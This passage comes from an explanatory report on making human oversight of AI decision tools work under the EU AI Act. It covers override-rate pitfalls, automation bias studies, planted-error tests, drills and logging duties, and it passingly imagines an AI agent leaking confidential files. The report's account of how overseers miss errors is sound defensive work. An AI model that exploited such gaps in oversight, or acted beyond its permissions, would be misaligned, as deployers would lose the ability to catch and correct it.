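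On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that are late, and last year it fined Germany €34 million over the whistleblower directive. Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. Until a state passes its implementing law, an overseer at a private platform there generally can't invoke Article 10 against the employer.

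The benefits office isn't a labour platform, so the directive doesn't apply to it. It could still adopt the rule by promising in its staff policy that no caseworker will suffer any disadvantage for an override made in good faith.

### The dispute over naviHealth

A performance target can undermine overseers who have formal authority, as happened at the US company naviHealth. The company manages care after hospital stays for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated naviHealth using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

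An algorithm called nH Predict estimated how many days of nursing home care each patient would need by comparing them with a database of 6 million others. Case managers ran it, collected the medical records and could recommend a longer stay. A physician then decided whether the insurer would keep paying, so on paper two qualified people had a say before any refusal.

According to the documents, case managers had a target in 2022 of keeping their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 within 1 per cent. The company calculated this across all of a case manager's patients. Under the 2023 target, if the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay for 101. If one patient needed five extra days, the case manager would miss the target unless the other nine left a total of four days early.

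Former case managers told STAT that missing the target exposed them to discipline, including dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Some described the algorithm as helpful and objected only to how managers used it. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former case manager, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal can't be attributed to the target alone.

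The second reviewer wasn't necessarily a better safeguard. When staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for longer care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth said the company was unaware of such complaints and trains physicians to read every document in a case.

UnitedHealth says naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives employees incentives to do so. It says medical directors base their decisions on Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said that the 1 per cent target was one of several measures, and that supervisors would look into the reasons when someone missed it. The company didn't dispute that the target existed. The disagreement is about how the target affected decisions, and the public evidence on that comes mainly from a few former employees,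 most of them anonymous.

The target concerned how long care after hospital lasted, so denial rates, which measure whether patients got that care at all, don't settle the question. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 10.9 per cent of requests for advance approval of such care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The insurer was automating its approval process over the same period.

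Families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023. Their complaint cites STAT's reporting and alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances in federal court*. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, as Becker's reports in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth honoured its contracts with patients, so the case doesn't test any law on human oversight.

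On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court let the defendants amend their answer and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

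Whatever the court decides, deployers can avoid setting staff targets for how closely outcomes match the system's predictions, because such targets count every correct override against the person who made it. The benefits office could instead measure how many suspensions and continued payments a second caseworker finds correct on review.

### Laux's case for checking the overseers

Overseers who are protected from pressure can still be unreliable. Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. The AI Act deals with competence but gives little guidance on making oversight effective. Levitina similarly argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) that neither the Act nor EU data protection law does enough to integrate overseers into systems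 of governance.

Laux borrows the remedy from democratic theory. Democracies assume that any official may fail, so they limit the damage through fixed terms, shared decisions, courts and public scrutiny. Laux proposes building the same distrust into AI oversight through six principles: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, enforceable accountability and transparency.

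In the benefits office, caseworkers could have a periodic mandate, overseeing the tool for six months and then rotating to other work, so that nobody spends years with it and starts to judge claims the way it does. Second reviews of a sample of claims would already count as collective decisions. Under limited powers, the manager who bought the tool, and who may want it to look successful, would not also judge whether overrides were justified. Claimants could hold the team accountable by appealing to someone outside it.

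These checks can conflict with the authority that overseers need. Requiring a second signature on every override makes the decision collective, but it also brings back a delay like the fraud team's three-hour one. Choosing when the second person reviews a decision resolves much of the conflict. An override of a suspension can take effect immediately, and a colleague can review a sample of overrides and acceptances the next day. If the override was wrong, the office has made one payment that it may have to recover. Requiring a second person's approval beforehand makes more sense for decisions that are hard to undo, such as letting an agent send confidential files to another organisation.

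Another objection is that the people who check the overseers are fallible too. Laux's approach doesn't remove that problem, but the checkers have different incentives and see different cases, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. A three-person office may have no such checkers of its own, but a neighbouring benefits office could review twenty of its files a month in exchange for the same service.

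### What an overseer needs to know to disagree

Staff who have the authority to override an AI system also need enough information to see when they should. AESIA holds that people should have the knowledge and tools to understand an AI system and, where possible, question it. Its guide gives the example of an insulin pump whose faulty sensor leads the system to propose the wrong dose. A doctor who sees only the dose may have no reason to doubt it. To catch the error, the doctor needs the blood reading, earlier readings to compare it with, and some sign of whether the sensor is working.

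A caseworker needs the evidence behind a recommendation and some evidence from other sources. The explanation "Earnings above the limit" only restates the conclusion. "Second employer, €2,300 a month, matched on name and date of birth, address not compared" shows the caseworker what might be wrong and where to look. Knowing how often the tool is wrong on similar claims also helps, since a caseworker might check more carefully if 22 in 100 recommendations are wrong than if 7 are.

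A precise number can discourage this kind of questioning. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, naviHealth's algorithm predicted 16.6 days in a nursing home, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to Ross and Herman, her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The algorithm based its prediction on the stays of similar patients, some of whom must have needed longer than the typical patient. Yet a company training document told case managers to ask nursing homes that objected to a discharge, "Why would this patient be any different?" Case managers instead needed a list of facts that would make a patient different.

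### What studies of explanations show

The EDPS (2025) questions the assumption that explainable AI improves human oversight. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explaining each output helps. People judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

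In five experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone, but they made little difference on easy mazes. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it.

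The two results are compatible, because an explanation can be persuasive without making an answer easier to check. At the benefits office, a fluent paragraph about why a claim looks suspicious might only make caseworkers more trusting. Putting the wage record next to the payslip, with the differing employer names highlighted, would let them check the match in seconds. Neither experiment involved professionals with heavy caseloads, so the office should try both screens on its own staff before paying for either.

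Training can give caseworkers information that the screen leaves out. They learn more from twenty real claims that the tool got wrong than from a lecture on automation bias, and they should practise overriding and stopping the tool as well as read about how to do it. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement in training and in updates to the system. For example, if caseworkers keep rejecting recommendations based on one employer's wage records, new colleagues should be told about the pattern in their first week.

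### How skill fades

Overseers can also lose the ability to judge a case without the system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the decline, but it suggests that a few months of using AI can be enough to weaken doctors' ability to find adenomas without it.

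Different skills fade at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If caseworkers are similar, they will stop noticing that a wage record looks wrong long before they forget how to calculate an entitlement, and an annual test of the benefit rules would miss that decline.

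The remedy is regular practice on real cases. Each caseworker could decide two claims a day that the tool hasn't assessed, chosen at random from the whole caseload. At 12 minutes each, the team's six claims would take 72 minutes a day, or 8 per cent of its review time. New caseworkers need more practice, because someone who joins after the tool arrives hasn't learned to assess claims without it. They could spend their first month entirely on such claims. The experienced team would review 69 of the tool's recommendations a day instead of 75, and the office has to account for that in its staffing plan.

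## Testing whether overseers catch errors

Overseers with working controls, real authority and regular practice may still miss most of a system's errors. Organisations often judge overseers by their override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that they change. This rate is easy to calculate, but it counts needless overrides as well as corrections.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose 10 per cent of the recommendations in the invented benefits office are wrong, and two teams each review 1,000 of them.

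| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 25% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 70 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Needless override rate | 5% | 10% |
| Correct recommendations changed | 45 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Override rate | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 75 | 165 |

With no review at all, there would be 100 wrong decisions. Team A reduces that number by a quarter and Team B raises it by two-thirds, but a report that gives only the override rate can't tell them apart. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *n* the needless override rate, then

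override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *n*

The office knows the override rate but none of the three quantities on the right-hand side. If it can find out *p*, the share of outputs that are wrong, the override rate puts a ceiling on the catch rate. Overseers who change 2 per cent of outputs when 10 per cent are wrong can't be catching more than a fifth of the errors. Without *p*, a 2 per cent override rate could mean that the overseers are inattentive or that the tool is very good.

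### Poland's 0.58 per cent

The Polish tool that sorted jobseekers into three profiles has one of the lowest override rates on record. Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to change a profile and were willing to, but very rarely did.

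Counsellors had reasons to leave profiles unchanged. They had to type a justification for any change, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every one. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* likewise attributes the low rate of changes mostly to lack of time, and partly to fear of repercussions from supervisors.

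But counsellors influenced the results in ways that a count of overrides would not include. They chose which preset answers matched what a jobseeker had told them, and the list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness. One counsellor recorded it as "too much competition" or as a lack of job-seeking skills, depending on the person. Another approach was to make sure that, whatever their score, homeless people ended up in the third profile, which offered the least support. A later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), describes staff who were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it.

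The overrides that did happen weren't necessarily corrections either. Training materials allowed counsellors to change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and answers, which invites them to act on a bad impression.

Nobody seems to have measured how many profiles were wrong. If 5 per cent were, overrides corrected at most 12 per cent of the errors. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, so the share of wrong profiles may well have been higher. The Polish case is good evidence that paperwork, surveillance and short interviews discourage overrides, but a catch rate can't be calculated from it. *How Context Matters*, a more recent study of the same system, also examines factors beyond the individual overseer, including policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

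### Spain's 95 per cent

VioGén, which Spanish police have used since 2007, scores the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again, and the score determines how much protection she gets. Officers kept the score in 95 per cent of cases, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which takes the figure from a 2014 study. Officials gave about the same figure ten years later in a New York Times investigation, republished as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

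Officers could raise a VioGén score but not lower it, so the 95 per cent includes any cases in which an officer thought the score was too high. The rule is defensible because it protects a woman from an officer who plays down the danger, but it makes the override rate even harder to interpret.

More worryingly, about 8 per cent of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14 per cent of those at low risk, reported further harm. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the victims (56 per cent) had been in one of those two groups, which made up 87 per cent of active cases in 2021. The periods don't match exactly, but the comparison suggests that the scores separated higher from lower risk to some extent. It can't show how many of the 55 an attentive officer would have recognised as in danger. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul of the programme, according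 to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so these figures describe the older version.

RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. About a hundred staff, called validators, decide whether its result fits the case. An official said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that validators agree with it "in 95% of cases, if not more". No published count supports this spoken estimate.

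According to a 2014 report, RisCanvi had rated 77 per cent of reoffenders medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57 per cent of non-reoffenders low risk (its specificity). An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 per cent of the people it flagged didn't reoffend. These figures are consistent if about 11 per cent of prisoners reoffend. Among 1,000 prisoners, the tool would then flag about 85 of the 110 who reoffend and about 380 of the 890 who don't.

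A prisoner can be a high risk and still not reoffend, and nothing in the file may distinguish that person from one who will. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that validators overlooked 380 errors. Agreeing with the tool may also be reasonable, since research presented by ICREA (2024), a Catalan research institution, found RisCanvi about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) found that people with algorithmic support predicted more accurately than people without it.

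An override may also fail to reach the people who use the score. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of several cases in which staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still used the original score to oppose parole. These cases would count as successful interventions in the override rate.

*El Estado algorítmico*, a law journal article on VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that the AI Act's oversight duty is ineffective in practice. Acceptance rates can't support that conclusion, and the duty doesn't apply yet. Deployers need to test overseers on cases where someone already knows the right answer.

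### How to plant errors

In a planted-error test, the deployer puts known wrong outputs among real ones and counts how many the overseers correct. Airports have used this method on security staff for more than twenty years, under the name threat image projection. Software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag, and the screener presses a button if they see a threat. Screeners who spot the item then learn that it was fictitious, and those who miss it also get a message. Because the software changes only the image, the test never puts a weapon near an aircraft.

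AESIA recommends something similar, a "forced error mode" that makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. In its example, an automatic system for granting aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct amount. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training.

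AESIA wants the forced error mode to work only in test environments, because a deliberate error in the live system could have real consequences. But staff in a test environment know they are being tested and may check more carefully than they would on a busy workday. The benefits office could use the mode before launch and then plant fictitious claims in the live queue, if it can keep them from taking effect.

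The best errors to plant are ones the tool has already made. The office can reuse claims that the tool wrongly suspended, with the personal details changed. Before the test, two experienced colleagues who won't take it should agree on the right answer for each claim, using only what a caseworker could see. The set should include hard cases, such as irregular earnings, because a test of only obvious mistakes will overstate the catch rate. To avoid the RisCanvi problem, each planted output should contradict evidence in the file, not merely turn out badly later.

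Making the fictitious claims look real takes more work than writing them. If a caseworker looks up the claimant in the housing register and finds nobody, they learn how to recognise a fake. Each fictitious claimant needs an entry in every system that caseworkers normally check, and a telephone number that the tester answers.

The payment and mailing systems hold a list of the planted claims' numbers and block any action on those claims, to keep them harmless. The tester checks that the block works on one claim before planting the rest, and checks the fixed list at 17:45 every day. The office should never plant a false record in a real household's claim, because one missed cleanup would stop that household's payments.

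Staff should know that tests occur, but not when. Secret tests would damage trust once someone discovered them, and knowing that any file might be a test encourages people to read every file. Results should lead to changes in training, screens and workloads. If caseworkers lose pay for missing planted errors, they can protect themselves by overriding every doubtful output, which raises the catch rate but harms the service.

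Errors also have to stay rare in tests. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search simulated baggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when one bag in a hundred did. A training session in which every third output is wrong will therefore overstate how well people catch errors at work.

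### What 42 out of 60 supports

The invented office plants three wrong recommendations a day for 20 working days, each in place of a real review. Caseworkers correct 42 of the 60, so the measured catch rate is 70 per cent.

Sixty errors are a small sample, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 57 to 80 per cent. The method used to calculate this range captures the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests. The office can fairly say that its caseworkers catch more than half of errors like these, but not that they catch at least 70 per cent. If they caught 48 of 60 in the next test, the ten-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Testing 240 errors would narrow the interval to about 64 to 75 per cent.

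Comparing individuals is even less reliable. A caseworker who catches 14 of 20 errors has the same 70 per cent catch rate, but the confidence interval runs from 48 to 85 per cent.

The office also needs to decide before the test how to count borderline answers. If caseworkers held five of the 18 uncorrected claims to ask for more documents, counting those as caught would raise the result to 78 per cent. A stricter rule, which also fits AESIA's example, counts an error as caught only when the caseworker enters the right decision in time.

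Planting only wrong recommendations doesn't measure needless overrides, so the following month the office also plants 60 correct ones. Caseworkers change three of them, or 5 per cent, with an interval of about 2 to 14 per cent. The team's overrides clearly help if the rate is 5 per cent, but at 14 per cent the team would spoil more than 12 correct recommendations in every 100 files while correcting seven wrong ones. The office should therefore also have a second caseworker review real decisions, to provide many more cases.

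With both rates measured, the ordinary override rate becomes useful. Rearranging the formula gives

*p* = (override rate − *n*) / (*c* − *n*)

An override rate of 11.5 per cent then implies that 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong. If the override rate rises to 18 per cent and the caseworkers haven't changed how they work, the tool's error rate has probably doubled to 20 per cent. This is only a rough alarm, because *c* and *n* are uncertain.

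The catch rate also covers only the files someone opens. If the 45 recommendations the team can't review each day took effect, the office would catch about 44 per cent of all wrong recommendations, not 70.

### Timed drills

A planted-error test measures judgement, mostly on one claim at a time. It won't show whether the office can hold forty claims before 17:45 or stop the tool while the team leader is away. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US investigators got mock weapons and explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Unlike projected images, those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including machines and searches.

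In an override drill, the tester adds forty fictitious claims with doubled earnings to the queue at 14:00 and starts timing immediately, without waiting for anyone to notice.

| Stage | Planned | In the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the pattern | 60 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Someone decides to hold the claims | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| The hold reaches the payment system | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
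| Someone confirms that it covers all forty | 5 minutes | 40 minutes |

The team passed because it finished at 16:40. If the fault had appeared at 15:30, the team would have finished at 18:10 at the same pace and failed. Confirmation took eight times as long as planned because nobody knew whose job it was, a problem the office can fix in an afternoon.

The office can practise the stop on the live system in the morning, well before the payment run. The tester tells the deputy that the tool has produced 400 recommendations and that the team leader is on a train. The deputy has to block new suspensions, and the tester checks the block with a made-up claim. The team then practises the restart. Later drills can be held late in the day, when two people are off sick, or right after a software update.

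Drills are good at finding faults but poor at proving reliability. If five drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, using the same 95 per cent standard. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 successes in a row, which is more drills than any small office will run.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have run planted-error tests on professionals for years, mostly in laboratories. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on classifying 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 per cent, and even very experienced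 ones only 46 per cent.

The researchers invented the suggestions, so the result doesn't depend on how good AI was in 2023. Better systems may even make errors harder to catch, because the errors become rarer and more plausible.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases with advice from GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. The half who got sound advice throughout scored 85 per cent on average, and the half who got deliberate errors in three cases scored 73 per cent. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, so awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Similarly, few testers refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's 2026 test of permission prompts.

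Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because each decision may look acceptable on its own. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between the two in each pair. A third of the participants worked alone, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

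Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, slightly more than chance. The generic AI still shifted their choices. People working alone slightly favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI discriminated against women and against Italians. An auditor looking only at the override rate would have missed this influence and judged the overseers independent.

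The participants were professionals, but the applicants' "job" was adding up numbers and the sums of money were small. Participants also earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the generic AI was more accurate than the other, at about 91 per cent against 85. In interviews, some participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. A deployer can provide that guidance, but it should also compare outcomes between groups, because planting errors in single files won't reveal this kind of bias.

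*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington study, found that people choosing job candidates favoured the group a biased AI preferred up to 90 per cent of the time. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason to disagree with any particular suggestion.

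*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) also reports encouraging evidence, from a US child maltreatment hotline where staff screened calls with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, which had the same effect as planting errors to test the staff. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Unlike participants in many laboratory studies, they had independent information, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history. The finding doesn't mean that they caught most of the errors.

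### Green's objection and the case for proof

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021; final version 2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Second, as a result, the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, give the public a false sense of security, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility by pointing to the person in the loop. Even so, keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US rules on government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

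One reply is that organisations should rely on oversight only where someone has shown that it works. Green largely agrees, and proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies produce evidence that any form of oversight they plan to use works and submit that evidence to public review. While the AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for compulsory testing of oversight. Article 14 as adopted doesn't mention such tests.

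The reply works reasonably well for the benefits office. Its errors are frequent, caseworkers can check them against payslips, and planting sixty claims a month is practical. The hotline study is also some evidence that people can do the job. But a test can only include errors that somebody has thought of. Nobody would have planted the duplicated wage file before it first happened. The result also goes out of date when staff leave or the supplier changes the software. And a deployer could choose easy errors, so someone from outside, perhaps a neighbouring office, should select them.

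The reply to Green's objection is much weaker for rare and severe failures. If an AI agent sends confidential files to a stranger once in 100,000 actions, the deployer can't plant the error that rarely and still measure whether people would notice it. Planting it more often would keep them more alert than they normally are. Green's objection stands for such failures, and the deployer should rely on permissions that make the action impossible.

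The test also needs a pass mark. If reviewers caught 70 per cent of errors in the 75 files they review each day, about 11 households a week would still be wrongly suspended. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a suspension does and how easily the office can reverse it, and a confidence interval measures neither.

The office could decide in advance that the whole interval must lie above 50 per cent. Catching 42 of 60 errors would pass, while catching 33 would fail, because that interval starts at about 42 per cent. If the team fails, the deployer can't count on its overseers to make the system safe, but must still have them because Article 14 requires oversight either way. The tool could then point caseworkers to mismatched records but not recommend suspensions until the team passes a new test.

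## Records that show the override works

A test covers only the weeks when the office ran it. To show that the override works the rest of the time, a deployer needs more than one kind of record. A screenshot of the override button, for example, doesn't show that the payment system responds when someone presses it.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

Saying "the override works" means that the override exists, staff can use it in time, they use it well, and faults lead to change. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false. In the invented benefits office, the button might work while the deputy has no account, or everyone might have an account but accept every recommendation.

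| Claim | Evidence | Provider's duties in the AI Act | Deployer's duties in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The override exists | Design documents, instructions | Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | None, apart from following the instructions |
| Staff can use it | Access lists, rotas, drills | Signed test reports (Annex IV) | Assign overseers (Article 26(2)); describe the oversight in an impact assessment (Article 27) |
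| Staff use it well | Case records, planted-error tests | Build in automatic logging (Article 12); keep the logs it controls (Article 19) | Monitor the system (Article 26(5)); keep the logs it controls (Article 26(6)) |
| Faults lead to change | Reviews, corrections, repeated tests | Monitor the system after sale (Article 72); correct it (Article 20) | Report risks and suspend use (Article 26(5)); update the impact assessment (Article 27(2)) |

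The provider has to finish the technical documentation before selling the system, keep it up to date, and keep it available to authorities for ten years after the sale. Annex IV lists the contents, which include a basic description of the user interface and an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. But the Act entitles the deployer only to the instructions for use. The benefits office can ask in its contract for the documentation's pages on oversight.

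The office can also ask the provider for test reports. Annex IV requires dated and signed reports of the tests the provider used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements in the same part of the Act. Those requirements include Article 14, so the provider should arguably have a signed report on its override and stop controls. The report would cover only the provider's test environment, so the office still needs its own drills.

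Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private deployers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out the oversight measures and what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Because the office writes the assessment before launch, it is evidence of a plan. An office could write "Caseworkers review every recommendation" in January and mean it, but the statement would be false by February, when the team is leaving 45 claims a day unreviewed. The office must update the assessment when it goes out of date, which is easier if the assessment includes numbers from the start.

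### What the logging duties leave out

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each match. It doesn't expressly require a benefits tool to record what a caseworker saw, what they chose or why. A log of every recommendation but no human decisions might satisfy the wording of Article 12, but nobody could use it to judge the oversight.

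The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the supplier hosts the tool, it probably holds the log of recommendations, while the office holds the log of payments. The office can match the two only if both use the same claim numbers and their clocks agree. If the payment system's clock is ten minutes slow, an override that missed the cut-off by arriving at 17:50 will be logged at 17:40, as if it had arrived in time.

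The retention periods also differ greatly. Three years after the sale, an authority could still read how the override was supposed to work, but the logs of its use might no longer exist.

The European Union's 2026 amendments did not fill these gaps, as they left Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 of the AI Act unchanged. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the relevant changes, which concern paperwork. Small and medium-sized providers, and slightly larger ones, may now use a simplified form for the technical documentation. A deployer may reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them. This saves work, but an old statement such as "a human checks all decisions" can be carried into the new document without anyone verifying it.

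The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' plans to monitor systems after sale. That is only three months before the duties for Annex III systems apply, so providers will have to start without them.

### The draft logging standard

A draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. Like prEN 18229-3, the draft on human oversight in the same series, it is mainly for providers.

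For the purposes of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition concerns the system itself, and the contents list has a heading for "natural persons involved in review" only under remote biometric identification. Another clause covers events that help the deployer monitor the system. These might include overrides, but a buyer should ask the supplier which human actions the tool logs.

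The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur. By that definition, the benefits office should log a recommendation that nobody opened before 18:00 and a hold that the payment system never confirmed, both of which a log of only completed actions would omit.

If a possible harm is irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to make sure that logs last until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. Suppose the office wrongly suspends a payment on 3 March, the household loses its home in August and a lawyer writes in November. If the office deletes its logs after six months, it will lose the evidence in September. An office that expects complaints up to a year after a decision should keep its override records for longer than a year.

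### One override, recorded

The hypothetical case of the part-time cleaner, whose wage record belonged to someone else, shows what a complete override record could contain. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Could the office rebuild it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Case and overseer | Claim 3107, caseworker C2 | Yes, if nobody shares logins |
| System version | Tool version 4.2; wage file loaded at 08:00 | Only if the supplier keeps a full history |
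| What the overseer saw | "Suspend. Second employer, €2,300 a month, matched on name and date of birth, address not compared"; payslips opened | No |
| Times | Recommended 09:00, opened 11:08, decided 11:20 | No |
| Available options | Continue, hold or suspend; all three controls connected; cut-off at 17:45 | No |
| Choice | "Continue" in place of "suspend" | Yes, if the software stores both |
| Reason | Wages belong to another person; deciding evidence: payslips | No, only a recollection |
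| Effect confirmed downstream | 11:21, payment system accepts the change; 18:00, it pays €420 | Yes, while the payment system keeps its records |

The software can fill in everything except the reason, so the record takes the caseworker little extra time. The last field has two entries because accepting a change and making a payment are different events. If the payment had failed at 18:00, anyone who saw only the 11:21 confirmation would have thought it had gone through.

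The office needs the same record when a caseworker accepts a recommendation. If it keeps detailed records only of overrides, it will have the least information about the decisions most likely to hurt someone, which are wrong suspensions that a caseworker approved. A recommendation that nobody opened needs only a shorter entry with the time, the version and what the default rule did.

### What the office has to capture at the time

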